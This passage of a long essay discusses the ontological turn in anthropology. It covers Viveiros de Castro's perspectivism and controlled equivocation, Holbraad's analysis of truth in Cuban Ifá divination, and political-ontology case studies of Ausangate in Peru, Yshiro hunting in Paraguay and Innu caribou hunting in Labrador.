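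So all that comes back is whatever both parties meet at one place and time. It need not be matter as physicists describe it, and Viveiros de Castro says that Amazonians seem to have no notion of matter as a universal substrate. Calling it "blood" only favours the human description. But it is nearly enough of a starting point for someone who thinks, as David Graeber later argued against Viveiros de Castro, that there is one world.

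### Souls, corpses and the step from species to peoples

All these worlds belong to species, so nothing yet follows about the differences between human peoples that anthropologists study. Viveiros de Castro connected the two through an anecdote that Lévi-Strauss took from a Spanish chronicle. In the Greater Antilles, a few years after Columbus arrived, the Spaniards sent out commissions to establish whether the natives had souls. Meanwhile, the natives drowned Spanish prisoners and watched the corpses to see whether they would rot.

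Lévi-Strauss first told the story to show that each side denied the humanity of the other. When he retold it in *Tristes Tropiques* (1955), he noticed a difference. The Spaniards relied on the social sciences and decided that the Indians were animals, while the Indians relied on the natural sciences and merely suspected that the Spaniards were gods. Viveiros de Castro goes further, arguing that the two sides meant different things when they asked whether the others were human. The Spaniards never doubted that the Indians had bodies, since animals have bodies too. The Indians took it for granted that the Spaniards had souls, as animals and spirits do, and wanted to know what kind of body these souls had.

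The anecdote illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence for it. It reached him at third hand, and anyone who suspected that a stranger was a god might reasonably check whether his body rots. The lectures contain better examples. Maurice Leenhardt, a missionary in New Caledonia, once suggested to his old friend Boesoou, a sculptor, that the missionaries had brought his people the idea of the spirit. Boesoou replied that they had always known about the spirit and that the missionaries had brought the body. More recently, a man of the Trio, who live in the Guianas, told the anthropologist Denise Fajardo why he no longer wanted to fight the neighbouring Kaxuyana. Now that he was a Christian, he thought of them as kin because they had the same body as he did, whereas a European convert would probably have mentioned their souls.

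If habits make bodies, then human groups can have different bodies. The Piro of Peru say that the "real food" they eat makes them different from white people. This lets Viveiros de Castro extend his argument from species to peoples, but it also makes the worlds of peoples much less separate than his discussion of jaguars suggests, because humans can change what they eat and whom they eat with. The Trio man and his old enemies came to share a body within one lifetime.

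### Controlled equivocation

Equivocation normally means using one word for two things. Viveiros de Castro thinks that anthropologists and their hosts are always in this position, like the lost man and the jaguars. A translator can't get rid of the equivocation but can stay aware of it. He calls this "controlled equivocation", in the sense that walking is a controlled way of falling.

His best example is the title of an album by the Brazilian singer Milton Nascimento. Nascimento spent two weeks with the Cashinahua of the Jordão river, who kept addressing him as *txai*. He was moved by their welcome and decided to call his next album *Txai*. A friend at an environmental organisation asked Viveiros de Castro for a sleeve note explaining that the word meant "brother". Viveiros de Castro replied that it could mean almost anything except that. A Cashinahua man uses *txai* for his real or possible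 brothers-in-law, certain other relatives, strangers and even enemies, but hardly ever for his own brother. The friend thought an album title meaning "Brother-in-law" would be ridiculous, and somebody else wrote the note.

Nascimento was partly right, because the Cashinahua welcomed him with *txai* just as a Brazilian might welcome a stranger with "brother". The two words have a similar purpose but imply different ideas of what connects people. Brothers are connected by the parents they share, while brothers-in-law are connected by their different relations to the same woman, who is sister to one and wife to the other. Viveiros de Castro derives two ideas of translation from this. If all men are brothers, their languages are like siblings, and the world they describe is the parent. Translating then means finding what two words have in common and setting aside the rest. If all men are brothers-in-law,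 translating means bringing out the difference between the words.

This is why he wants a translation to strain the translator's own language. "Brother" reads smoothly in Portuguese but loses the Cashinahua idea. "Brother-in-law" sounds absurd, and readers can make sense of it only by changing their notion of how one befriends a stranger. Viveiros de Castro takes up the common saying that a translator is a traitor and, following the German critic Walter Benjamin, argues that a good translator betrays the language he is translating into.

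Viveiros de Castro accuses Greg Urban, a colleague he admires, of betraying the Shokleng's concepts instead of his own. Urban wrote that for the Shokleng of southern Brazil, people create the organisation of society by talking, whereas jaguars and pine trees are simply out there. But in Shokleng myths, the first people carved jaguars and tapirs out of pine wood and painted them with the marks of their ceremonial groups, which is how the jaguar got its spots and the tapir its stripes. In the myth, the groups existed first and people made the jaguars. Urban concluded that the creation of the animals was a metaphor for the creation of the community. Nobody knows whether the Shokleng would agree, and this interpretation left Urban's own distinction between what is given and what is made unchanged.

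The advice is good, and a translator can follow it without believing in many worlds. Viveiros de Castro goes further and says that the greatest error is to imagine a single meaning underneath the equivocation, but his own example does not support this claim. He could correct the sleeve note because he and the Cashinahua agreed about who was whose sister. Controlling an equivocation requires some common ground, which a machine would also need to restate other people's values.

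### A type or a bomb

On 30 January 2009, Descola and Viveiros de Castro debated perspectivism and animism at the Maison Suger in Paris. Latour (2009), in *Perspectivism*, an editorial for the magazine *Anthropology Today*, called the debate a *disputatio*, like the formal debates of a medieval university. The editorial's subtitle, "Type or Bomb?", sums up their disagreement. Descola treated perspectivism as a type, placing it in his table of four ontologies as a variety of animism that only some peoples have. Latour explains that Viveiros de Castro had proposed the term for a way of relating to non-humans that did not fit within the opposition of nature and culture. Viveiros de Castro saw perspectivism as a bomb that would destroy the assumptions behind any such table.

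He had already given his reason in the 2004 essay on equivocation. Anthropologists compare how different minds represent one world, while perspectivists compare the worlds that go with different bodies. So perspectivism is itself a kind of anthropology, and an anthropologist who describes it as one people's picture of the world thereby treats it as false.

That seems too quick. A historian can list a religion among others without refuting followers who say it is the only true one. Descola's table may leave out what a perspectivist would say about Descola, but it can still be right about which peoples hold the view. On that question, Descola has the stronger case. Viveiros de Castro argues in his lectures that because humans see themselves as humans and animals see humans as something else, animals *must* see themselves as humans. But in Descola's account, the Achuar hold that monkeys see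 the Achuar as human too. If so, animism doesn't logically entail perspectivism, and anthropologists have to find out which peoples hold it case by case.

### The Kayapo, the Makuna and everyone else

According to the American anthropologist Terence Turner, who began working with the Kayapo of central Brazil in 1962, the Kayapo do not share this view. In *Beauty and the Beast*, Turner (2017) grants that they see much of what they are in animals, which have spirits as well as bodies and keep separate places for resting, feeding and holding ceremonies. But he compares humans and animals to partly overlapping circles in a Venn diagram, with the amount of overlap varying by species. The Kayapo say, for example, that only humans use fire to make fire.

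Turner finds the same point in a myth that Lévi-Strauss had made famous. His 2009 essay on the subject has since appeared in Portuguese as *A crise do estruturalismo tardio* (Turner 2026). In the myth, people can at first only warm small pieces of meat in the sun, while the jaguars roast large pieces on a burning log in their house. Then men carry off the log, break it up in their village and light other fires with it. Lévi-Strauss took the fire as a sign for cooking, but the jaguars could already cook. People became fully human by lighting one fire from another. Turner thinks that Lévi-Strauss reduced such stories to sets of fixed signs, and that some of his successors still do.

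If Turner is right, the function R has gaps. A jaguar calls something beer, but nothing he does counts as lighting a fire from a fire. A perspectivist could reply by citing Aparecida Vilaça's account of the Wari', another Brazilian people. The Wari' know that a jaguar kills with its teeth and eats its meat raw, but they say the jaguar sees himself shooting the prey with arrows, taking it home and telling his wife to cook it. Perhaps the Kayapo are also describing only what animals look like to humans. This reply is less convincing for the myth, because it shows the jaguars at home.

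Alcida Rita Ramos, of the University of Brasília, is more worried about how perspectivists collect their evidence. In *The Politics of Perspectivism* (2012), she observes that since the 1990s they have written many books in which Amazonian peoples with different languages and histories appear much the same. Each book makes the theory look better suited to the region and encourages the next. She has a point, since findings by researchers who start from the same theory are not independent evidence for it.

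Ramos also complains that Viveiros de Castro cuts short passages out of other people's ethnographies and pastes them together. His lectures contain a list of this kind, which he calls a random sample, but every item on it is a case where perspectivism occurs. The list shows that the idea occurs in places as far apart as Peru, Canada and Malaysia, but not how common it is or how much it matters to those who hold it. The Makuna are one of his favourite examples, and Ramos accepts that their jaguars and humans exchange points of view. But *yurupary*, which is at once an institution, a theory and the power that moves the world, is what holds Makuna thought together. It takes in jaguars, people, spirits, ritual objects and places, so a quotation about what jaguars see leaves most of it out.

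She also has a political worry, that lay readers may take perspectivists' constant writing about predation and cannibalism literally. In the late 1980s, Brazilian generals argued for breaking up Yanomami land into 19 "islands", citing newspaper stories about Yanomami violence that drew on the work of the American anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. Perspectivists had nothing to do with that, but it shows how anthropologists' language can be used against the people they describe.

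Viveiros de Castro had already conceded some of this. In the lectures, he says that Amazonian peoples develop the idea very unevenly, and that his contrast with the West may be too symmetrical to be more than a "speculative fiction". In *Exchanging Perspectives*, he adds that some Amazonian peoples deny that present-day animals have spirits, though they usually hold that each species has a spirit master. Dierickx defends the sharp line between "them" and "us" as a way to unsettle Western concepts. On this reading, perspectivism is a thought experiment with Amazonian ideas rather than a report of what particular people believe.

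A thought experiment does not have to be typical of Amazonia, which answers the charge of oversimplifying but also means that it cannot show what Amazonians take to exist. Vilaça's report can show what the Wari' take to exist.

The dispute has done little to discredit controlled equivocation. Ramos rejects most of the theory but calls controlled equivocation the essence of the ethnographer's work. She would like indigenous people to practise it too. She says books about perspectivism treat the Indian as a ventriloquist's puppet, even though some Indians now have doctorates in anthropology. One of them, the Baniwa scholar Luciano, expects that indigenous researchers will soon be studying white people, including anthropologists.

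## Holbraad and Pedersen: a method, not a claim about reality

Martin Holbraad and Morten Axel Pedersen keep Viveiros de Castro's advice to translators but take no position on how many worlds there are. Anthropologists call this method recursivity, because the fieldworker's findings reshape the concepts used to analyze them. Holbraad developed the idea through fieldwork with diviners in Havana, and much of the debate about the method has focused on that case.

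### Why a description might need new concepts

Holbraad and Pedersen begin with a surprise familiar to anthropology students. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz wrote that certain Balinese calendars show what kind of day it is rather than how much time has passed. A student who reads this may briefly feel she no longer knows what time is. Usually somebody then explains the surprise away, as the British anthropologist Maurice Bloch did when he argued that such calendars help local elites keep their position.

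Holbraad and Pedersen would rather dwell on the surprise and ask what time must be for a calendar like this to make sense. They treat ethnography, the record of what fieldworkers see and hear, as a source of concepts, while most anthropologists apply concepts they already have. They think this method works for any people and any subject, and mention studies of fashion and public management as well as spirits.

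In a chapter of *Comparative Metaphysics*, edited by Charbonnier, Salmon and Skafish (2016), Holbraad argues that if a people's concept lies beyond what the anthropologist's concepts can express, the anthropologist has to create new concepts before describing it. Otherwise the description will be absurd, as when an ethnographer reports that twins are birds, and anthropologists usually deal with the absurdity by attributing it to the people as their "belief". He contrasts such cases with Durkheim and Mauss's report that the Zuñi of New Mexico recognise seven directions in space instead of four. Durkheim and Mauss needed only their own ideas of space, number and direction to say this, so the Zuñi idea cannot have been very foreign to them.

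The choice is less stark than this suggests. The Zuñi directions are the familiar four plus up, down and the centre. The centre is an odd direction, since a person standing there cannot move towards it, so even the easy case stretches the word "direction" a little. Concepts differ by degrees, and anthropologists can often stretch theirs as they go along, which makes the method less dramatic but not wrong.

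### The oracle that cannot err

Ifá is a form of divination that enslaved Yoruba people brought to Cuba from West Africa. Its fully initiated diviners are called *babalawos*, or "fathers of secrets". The diviner may tell a client with a health complaint that witchcraft caused it or, just as likely, that he should have an x-ray. The diviner may even be a qualified physician. A friend could give the same advice, but practitioners think it is special when it comes from the oracle, because "in Ifá there are no lies and no mistakes".

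In *Truth beyond doubt*, Holbraad asks what truth would have to be for diviners to be talking sense when they say that a statement like "John is bewitched" cannot be wrong. Most people think a statement is true if it represents the facts accurately. On that view, "John is bewitched" is like "it is raining", which may be correct but could have been wrong, and someone who says it cannot be wrong seems not to understand what a statement is. Anthropologists since Edward Tylor and James Frazer have instead assumed that diviners describe the world, so they have had to explain how sensible people could believe something so odd.

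Philosophers recognise several kinds of statement that cannot be false, and Holbraad considers whether the diviner's statement that John is bewitched could be one of them. "Bachelors are unmarried men" is true because of what the words mean, but nothing in the meaning of "John" makes him bewitched. Anyone who thinks "I exist" must be right, but the diviner is talking about someone else. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that some facts we discover about what a thing is, such as that water is H₂O, could not have been otherwise. But these facts are always true, whereas John was fine last month and may be free of the sorcery next week if he carries out the right ritual. Holbraad therefore needs a kind of truth that is both certain and temporary.

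His solution is that the diviner is redefining John, not describing him. A definition cannot misrepresent what it defines, and this one holds only until another replaces it. Holbraad calls such statements "infinitions", a word that Viveiros de Castro suggested to him. They resemble a registrar's words at a wedding, which create the marriage rather than report it. An infinition goes further because it changes what John is, not only his legal position.

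Holbraad treats objects in the same way. Diviners called babalawos spread a consecrated powder on a board and mark the oracle's signs in it with their fingers. They use the word *aché* for both the powder and power. The Center for the Study of World Religions (2026) at Harvard describes this power as a cosmic force that usually comes from the Supreme Being and takes different forms in people, words and the natural world. In *Truth in Motion* (2012), Holbraad takes the diviners literally. He treats the powder as power, rather than as a symbol of it, and asks what power must then be. A finger can push the loose grains aside, and the gods become present in the marks this leaves, so he comes to think of the power as a kind of movement.

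### No verdict on whether it works

Holbraad argues only that if the babalawos are making sense, then truth in Ifá is something like infinition. This implies nothing about whether anyone has bewitched John or whether the ritual will cure him.

In an interview with the journal Glass Bead, Holbraad says that anthropologists should refuse to decide which ontology is better or truer. They may choose as human beings, but as anthropologists they are "conduits, not legislators". He compares their training to that of actors under the Polish director Jerzy Grotowski, who worked to rid their bodies of habits that might interfere with a role. The comparison suits the method, since an actor can play Agamemnon well without having a view on whether Agamemnon existed. Viveiros de Castro, who took part in the same interview, doubts that anthropologists can separate their professional role from their predicament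 as inhabitants of a damaged planet. Graeber complained more harshly that anthropologists who never say what is real leave Western science safe from challenge.

Infinition is also Holbraad's concept, not the diviners', though he says that concepts of this kind are close equivalents of the native ones. Readers therefore have to judge it by how well it fits what Cubans say and do. In one respect it fits awkwardly. A client who has been ill for a month wants to know why. If the verdict makes him bewitched, it cannot explain why he was ill before he came, just as a registrar's words cannot make a couple married since last year. Holbraad could answer that the verdict also redefines John's past, so that he is now someone whom witchcraft made ill. That answer is consistent, but it is very different from what "your illness is due to witchcraft" seems to mean.

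### The doubters

Holbraad himself reports that some Cubans who take part in divination doubt what the oracle tells them. Graeber saw no reason to build a theory of truth on what the diviners say when other participants disagree with them. In Heywood's summary, Holbraad answers that people who doubt a verdict are doubting whether it was divination at all, not claiming that real divination can be false. In the same way, a wedding guest who learns that the registrar was an impostor will say that no wedding took place, rather than that there was a false one.

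This is a good answer, but it also suggests a simpler reading of what the diviners mean. Mathematicians say that a proof cannot be wrong, and if they find an error in one, they conclude that it was never a proof. They still think that what a proof establishes is true in the ordinary sense. A babalawo could similarly mean that whatever turns out to be mistaken was not Ifá, and that when Ifá does say that John is bewitched, somebody really has bewitched him. This reading makes sense of the claim that Ifá makes no mistakes without changing the ordinary idea of truth, and it allows the verdict to be about last month's illness.

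Fieldwork could help decide between these readings. If verdicts are infinitions, people should doubt them only because of a flaw in the diviner or the procedure. In the same way, people don't judge whether a wedding was valid by how the couple behave afterwards. If verdicts are more like proofs, a clear x-ray or a recovery without any ritual could also make people doubt that Ifá had spoken.

Other scholars have looked for a less radical account. Bråten (2016) reinterprets Holbraad's diviners from a realist standpoint and shifts attention from truth alone to how truth relates to doubt. Volkova (2021), in *The Critique of Anthropological Reason*, finds a contradiction in Holbraad's argument and turns to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, which argues that people can doubt some things only because they hold others fixed. In Havana, people may hold the oracle's infallibility fixed while they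 doubt a particular diviner.

### Does the method need its own view of reality?

Laidlaw and Heywood (2013), in *One more turn and you're there*, challenge the claim that the turn is only a method. As Heywood explains the objection, an anthropologist who expects fieldwork to transform concepts directly must already think it possible that concepts and things are not separate categories. Philosophers from Baruch Spinoza to Gilles Deleuze, whom proponents of the turn often cite, have held that the two are not separate. But this is a claim about reality, and many people reject it. It is unclear how the method would work among people who keep ideas and things strictly apart. Pedersen holds that anthropologists should take difference seriously wherever they find it, which would presumably include this strict separation.

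Holbraad writes in *No Sugar, Please! Tobacco Anthropology and the Merits of Contingent Conceptualisation* that ethnographic realities and the concepts they generate differ in kind. This is hard to reconcile with his chapter for Charbonnier and colleagues, where he writes that the concepts are the ethnographic materials in a sharpened form.

Recursivity in its modest form does not require merging concepts and things. When European zoologists learned that the platypus lays eggs, they changed their concept of a mammal without having to think that the concept and the animal were one. An anthropologist can revise the concept of truth in the same way after listening to babalawos. The objection is stronger against the claim that powder is power, if Holbraad means it as more than a way of making sense of the diviners, because holding that claim requires some view about what powders are.

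Heywood also worries that the argument is circular. Holbraad describes diviners whose statements transform the things they are about, and in doing so he transforms the concept of truth. This suits the diviners in Havana, but an anthropologist whose hosts prized fixed definitions would not learn from them to revise concepts. A defender could reply that anthropologists should revise concepts so that they can describe people without making them talk nonsense, which they need to do everywhere, and not because the diviners set an example.

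### The same conclusion everywhere

If each people can change the anthropologist's concepts, different peoples should change them in different ways. Candea (2016), in *We Have Never Been Pluralist*, and Michael Scott observe that anthropologists of the turn tend to reach similar conclusions instead. Whether they study Melanesian gifts or Amazonian hunters, they tend to conclude that relations are more basic than things and that things are always becoming something else, which is roughly Deleuze's view. Scott calls this view an ontology in its own right, with "relations all the way down".

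Holbraad himself gives an example that counts against his argument. Roy Wagner had described the *habu*, a curing rite in which Daribi men impersonate the ghosts they blame for an illness. As Holbraad retells it, the men improvise like jazz musicians, bending the conventional distinction between the living and the dead to make something new. Wagner called this invention. Holbraad admits that invention and infinition are almost the same concept, although invention comes from the highlands of New Guinea and infinition from inner-city Havana.

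Candea thinks the similarity arises because these anthropologists keep contrasting the peoples they study with the same West, that of Descartes, Kant and individualism. Peoples described only as the opposite of that West will look alike. He has yet to find one of these anthropologists setting out to unsettle "our western Deleuzian assumptions". He also reports Laidlaw and Heywood's complaint that proponents claim the authority of fieldwork in real places but treat their accounts as philosophical experiments when someone produces a counterexample. Candea wants to keep the contrast between "them" and "us", but he thinks anthropologists must also compare different peoples with one another.

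Holbraad replies that his critics have separated the concepts from the fieldwork. He pictures an anthropological concept as the tip of a cone lying on its side, with everything the fieldworker recorded at the wide end. In this picture, concepts may look alike even though the recorded material behind them differs.

A side-by-side comparison partly supports him. The Daribi *habu* is powerful only if the performance is a fresh break with convention, while Cuban clients value Ifá because it makes no mistakes, and would be alarmed to hear that a diviner had improvised. So the two peoples want different things from their rites, even though Holbraad's and Wagner's concepts are nearly interchangeable. This is a good reason to keep the concepts attached to the fieldwork, but also to distrust the concepts themselves. Readers will learn more about what the Daribi or the Cubans value from the record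 of what they do than from the word "invention" or "infinition".

### From truth to values

Even if there is only one world, the method can still help someone state what other people value. Suppose a woman in Havana wants to consult Ifá before an operation. An outsider who takes the oracle for a source of information will say that she values reliable knowledge about her health, and may conclude that a second medical opinion would serve her better. If Holbraad is right, this is like offering an engaged couple a good forecast of how long they will stay together, which they may welcome but which does not marry them. If a verdict is instead more like a proof, the outsider has understood her better, though she may still think that no doctor can know what Ifá knows. An outsider who never asked Holbraad's question would probably not notice both possibilities.

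To find out which is correct, the outsider would have to ask her and watch what she accepts as a substitute, because an account that makes sense of her words may still be wrong about what she wants.

The method is less useful once a verdict affects someone who does not accept it. If John hears that he is bewitched, he may suspect a neighbour. The neighbour will want to say that he did nothing, in the ordinary sense, and learning that truth in Ifá has little to do with representing facts will not help him.

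## When people in conflict disagree about what exists

John's neighbour has to live with the verdict of an oracle that he may not trust. Governments, companies and Indigenous peoples often have a similar problem in disputes over land and wildlife, when one side takes account of beings that the other does not recognise. Political ontology is the study of such conflicts. Its best-known scholars are Mario Blaser, of Memorial University of Newfoundland, Marisol de la Cadena, a Peruvian anthropologist at the University of California, Davis, and the Colombian anthropologist Arturo Escobar. Blaser and de la Cadena jointly introduced an early collection of papers in the journal of the World Anthropologies Network (2009).

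They took part of the idea from the Dutch philosopher Annemarie Mol, who watched hospital doctors deal with atherosclerosis, a disease of the arteries, for her book *The Body Multiple* (2002). In the consulting room the disease was pain a patient felt when walking, and in the laboratory it was a thickened artery wall under a microscope. The two did not always go together. Mol concluded that what a disease is depends partly on what people do with it, and she called the choice between such practices "ontological politics". Blaser, in *The Threat of the Yrmo* (2009), borrows her account of how professionals still treat the disease as one thing. Sometimes they combine their findings as views of a single object and drop those that don't fit. Other times they keep the findings in separate places, so that nobody has to choose between them. Blaser thinks officials do both with what Indigenous people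 tell them about animals.

### The mountain above Cuzco

In early December 2006, more than a thousand peasants came to the main square of Cuzco, in southern Peru, to protest against a planned mine on Sinakara, a peak in the same chain as Ausangate. Sinakara has a Catholic sanctuary that draws thousands of pilgrims a year, and its brotherhoods and ritual dancers joined the protest. On some banners, protesters promised to defend "our cultural patrimony".

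In *Indigenous Cosmopolitics in the Andes*, de la Cadena (2010) describes demonstrating there with her friend Nazario Turpo, a Quechua ritual specialist from a village at the foot of Ausangate. She opposed the mine because it would destroy the pastures where families grazed their alpacas and sheep. Turpo agreed, but he expected something worse, that Ausangate would not allow a mine on Sinakara and could kill people in its anger. De la Cadena could not believe this, but she could not take his words as a metaphor either. She calls beings like Ausangate "earth-beings", a translation of the Quechua *tirakuna*.

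Back in the countryside, she found that many people shared Turpo's view. The district's teachers, merchants and officials agreed that Ausangate could react, but disagreed about how dangerous its reaction would be and how to deal with it. The newly elected mayor, who had a university degree in animal husbandry, told her that a mine would hurt tourism. He added that the mountains demand respect and that inexplicable accidents happen when they do not get it. He thought preventing accidents was part of a mayor's job.

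The words on the banners meant less to Turpo than de la Cadena had assumed. "Cultural patrimony" made her think of Machu Picchu, so she asked him whether Ausangate was the same as Machu Picchu. He said no, because he knew Ausangate much better. He had only recently begun taking tourists to Machu Picchu and was not yet sure what it liked. He wasn't against mining as such. The older miners had dug tunnels, and people could still deal with a mountain that had tunnels in it. Modern companies dig open pits and can remove a whole mountain in less than a year.

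When de la Cadena returned in 2008, she heard a rumour that the mine had been called off, perhaps because it would not have been profitable. If that was the reason, nobody in authority had to decide whether to take Ausangate's anger into account.

Turpo's father, Mariano, had been in a similar alliance. In the 1950s and 1960s he led local peasants against the owner of the hacienda, the large estate that had taken over their land, with support from Marxist activists from the cities. Both he and the activists wanted "to recover land", but they meant fields and pastures, while he meant the *ayllu*, a community of people, animals, crops and mountains that look after one another. He recalled that the mountain Ausangate had been ignoring the villagers because, without their pastures, they could not care for it. The alliance won without the activists needing to know that they were also helping to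 restore relations with Ausangate. Peruvians remember its success as part of the country's land reform.

### A hunting programme in Paraguay

The Yshiro live along the Paraguay River in the Chaco, a region of dry forest and cattle ranches. In 1999, after a four-year ban, they heard that the government would allow commercial hunting again, and their new federation asked for permits to hunt capybara, caiman and anaconda. The parks authority could not afford inspectors, so the federation turned to Prodechaco, a development project with European Union funding. Its directors agreed to help if the hunting was sustainable. One of them explained that the number of animals had to stay constant over the years.

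Everyone accepted this goal, but they disagreed about what keeps the number constant. The officials thought it depended on how many animals the hunters killed, so they relied on quotas from biologists. Many Yshiro thought it depended mainly on how people treated one another. In their account, each animal comes from a *bahlut*, the original being of its kind, which gives animals to people through shamans. People must share these gifts with one another, and when they stop, the animals become scarce. The Yshiro word *yrmo* means both their territory and the cosmos that this exchange sustains.

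The Yshiro discussed the programme at length in community meetings. A respected shaman said it was contradictory to want plenty of animals forever without sharing the gifts of the bahluts widely. A Pentecostal pastor asked whether good Christians should leave out the poor Paraguayan neighbours who had helped them in hard times. The Yshiro decided that the federation should be the only middleman between the hunters and the hide exporters, so that some of the money would reach every household. A Yshiro leader told the officials that without this arrangement the animals would diminish. The officials granted the monopoly without asking what he meant. In a press statement, Prodechaco said that Yshiro customs of reciprocity would make the hunters easier to manage.

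The rules allowed only Yshiro to hunt and barred them from private land. Once the season began in 2000, single mothers teamed up with Paraguayan neighbours who had the equipment, and hunters went onto ranches and over the border into Brazil. Within two months officials were talking of "devastation", and a newspaper reported that the Yshiro had sold their permits. From 2001 the government created an environmental prosecutor's office, increased policing in the area and turned most of the traditional Yshiro territory into a biosphere reserve, without meaningful consultation.

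Blaser argues that the programme failed because two worlds had met without the officials noticing. The facts he reports suggest this is only part of the explanation. The hunters had stayed within the biologists' quota, so the hunting was still sustainable by the officials' definition. But they had broken the rules about property and borders, and Prodechaco had insisted on the property rule to avoid antagonising powerful landowners. A historian who had never heard of bahluts could explain much of this as a conflict between ranchers and the people whose territory they had bought up, but would probably misread the partnerships with Paraguayans. These looked to the officials like a trade in permits, while many Yshiro thought such sharing kept the animals coming.

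The misunderstanding was also less complete than Blaser's term for it, "uncontrolled equivocation", implies. The term describes speakers who do not know they are talking about different things, but the officials had heard the Yshiro reason and thought it irrelevant. In a note, Blaser admits that he and the federation's leaders read a draft of the press statement and did not correct it. One reason he gives is that Indigenous people have learned to keep quiet about whatever outsiders will not take seriously.

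### Caribou and atîku

On 28 January 2013 the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, in eastern Canada, banned caribou hunting for five years. Surveys had put the George River herd at 800,000 animals in 1990 and 27,000 in 2012. The next day Prote Poker, the grand chief of the Innu Nation, called the ban unjustifiable and said the Innu would keep hunting. Blaser, in *Is Another Cosmopolitics Possible?* (2016), explains that Innu elders expected the ban to cause the loss officials wanted to prevent.

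The Innu call the animals *atîku*. In their account, atîku have wills of their own and a master, Kanipinikassikueu, who was once a man from a starving group and married into the herd. He persuades atîku to give themselves to hunters, who in return must share the meat, waste nothing and treat the bones properly. The elders had also noticed the decline. They blamed younger Innu who sold meat and let dogs carry off the remains, and they thought the Innu could repair the relationship only by hunting as they should. One elder, Ponas Nuke, feared that if the Innu stopped hunting, Kanipinikassikueu would one day ask them who they were.

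The two sides counted different things. Biologists distinguish herds by range and genetics and protect some of them separately. An Innu hunter charged with illegal hunting heard that a radio collar from a protected herd had turned up far to the north, where the George River animals migrate. He concluded that atîku wanted to go there. Since for the Innu there is only atîku, he saw no sense in a law that protected one part of it.

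During the same years, the province was planning a six-billion-dollar hydroelectric project on the Churchill River. At a public hearing, an elder warned that the beings who lived in a hill beside the falls would destroy the dam. The review panel used what the Innu knew about migration in its chapter on wildlife but put the spirits under heritage and culture. The panel was using both methods that Mol described in the hospital. It added the usable part of the Innu account to the biologists' findings and kept the rest where it could not affect the decision.

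Atîku became a serious matter for the government only when it put the dam at risk. In 2011 the Innu communities had ratified an agreement that let the project proceed. By late 2012, with rumours of a ban on hunting spreading, many who had voted for the agreement said a ban would violate it, and the Innu still had to vote on one of its parts. Meanwhile, Blaser and his Innu colleagues suggested to local wildlife officers that the Innu Nation enforce the elders' hunting rules instead. Following those rules takes much time and work, so hunters would probably kill fewer animals. The elders would be caring for atîku and the officers for caribou, and neither would have to adopt the other's reasons. In December the officers were thinking of sending the proposal to their superiors. Then the ministers, under public pressure, announced the ban. The Innu kept hunting, and officers watched them from helicopters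 but made no arrests.

### What an agreement can hide

In each of these conflicts, people agreed on a word or a policy, or came close to it, although they valued different things.

| Shared word or policy | What one side valued | What the other side valued | What could divide them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recover land", 1960s | Activists: fields and pastures for peasants | Mariano Turpo: the ayllu, including Ausangate | An offer of better land elsewhere |
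| No mine at Sinakara, 2006 | De la Cadena: pastures and incomes | Nazario Turpo: also peace with Ausangate | Full compensation for the pastures |
| Sustainable hunting, 2000 | Officials: a stable number of animals | Many Yshiro: exchange with the bahluts | A friend without a permit |
| Hunting by the elders' rules, 2012 | Wildlife officers: fewer caribou killed | Innu elders: good relations with atîku | A herd that keeps shrinking |

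The third item in the last column happened in Paraguay, and the others are hypothetical. Mariano's alliance lasted because nobody made the activists such an offer. The Labrador compromise might have lasted for years, but if the herd had kept shrinking, the officers would have wanted to stop the hunt and the elders to improve it. Hidden differences like these can be harmless for a long time and may even help people work together. They matter when someone outside the original conversation uses the agreed words to decide a new case.

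The Labrador case also shows how both sides could be right about the future. If the province had enforced its ban and the herd had recovered, the biologists would have saved the caribou. But a generation of Innu would have grown up without hunting, sharing the meat or looking after the bones. Much of what the elders meant by atîku would be gone, even though Labrador had more of the same animals, and an official who measured success by the size of the herd would not notice the loss.

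### A world of many worlds

Political ontologists use the word "pluriverse" for the alternative to a single world. De la Cadena takes the word from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who used it for a world of many states that may become enemies. Escobar has done much to spread it in books such as *Designs for the Pluriverse* (2018), where he connects it with the call by Mexico's Zapatista movement for a world in which many worlds fit. These worlds overlap, as they did for Nazario Turpo, who lived in a world with Ausangate but also worked for a tourist agency and flew to Washington to help curate a museum exhibit.

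Proponents of the pluriverse want people to do more than tolerate one another's beliefs. When the Yshiro explained their plans, two biologists from a Spanish environmental group were in the audience, worried that the animal studies behind the programme were poor. One said that the biologists had no problem with the Yshiro using their traditions, which were important and good for the communities, and that their only problem was with the studies. This tolerance required nothing of the biologists, because they had already decided that the traditions had no bearing on how many animals there would be.

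De la Cadena wants the public decision about the mine to consider what Ausangate is, alongside jobs and economic growth. She does not ask for this consideration to prevail. Some people would deny that the mountain has a will, and others would accept that it does and risk its anger for a better living. But nobody could settle the matter beforehand by calling that anger a belief. Some countries have done something similar through law. Ecuador's 2008 constitution grants rights to "Nature or Pachamama", the Andean earth-being, and other countries have made rivers or mountains legal persons.

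A town council could adopt this procedure without any view on how many worlds there are. It would only have to let residents describe a danger in their own terms and answer them in the same part of the report where it answers everyone else. The claim that there really are many worlds adds that, in Turpo's world, a company that removes Ausangate destroys someone.

The pluriverse is much more persuasive as an account of what people owe to other beings and stand to lose than as a reason to treat two forecasts as equally good. A landslide would bury people who respect Ausangate along with people who think it is rock, so the council still has to ask whether a mine makes landslides more likely. A Yshiro friend told Blaser that catching fish doesn't affect how many are in the river, because the fish come with the birds of rain. If he is wrong, everyone on the river will run out of fish, whatever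 they take fish to be.

Blaser's later paper makes more modest claims in places. Latour had argued that no common world exists yet and that people have to build one. Blaser replies that building a common world can destroy others, as when a government makes caribou the only thing that counts by threatening to arrest people who hunt atîku. But he writes in a note that when he advises treating some conflicts as ontological, he mainly means staying agnostic about what the parties disagree on. An analyst can follow that advice and still conclude, after looking, that the parties disagree about one world.

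### People who do not look traditional

In *Ontological anthropology and the deferral of critique* (2014), Bessire and Bond argue that the turn does political harm. Lucas Bessire worked with the Ayoreo, another people of the Chaco. Some of them were among the last people on earth to avoid contact with outsiders, and left the forest only about a decade before the article. They had decided that the mythical order of their universe was immoral and given it up, and they now valued change, though an anthropologist might expect them to have the least modern ontology of all. This left them worse off in one respect, because governments and aid organisations often reserve special protection for Indigenous people who are visibly different, and these Ayoreo no longer seemed different in the right way. Bessire and Bond think that anthropologists who look for true difference in myths help to set this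 standard.

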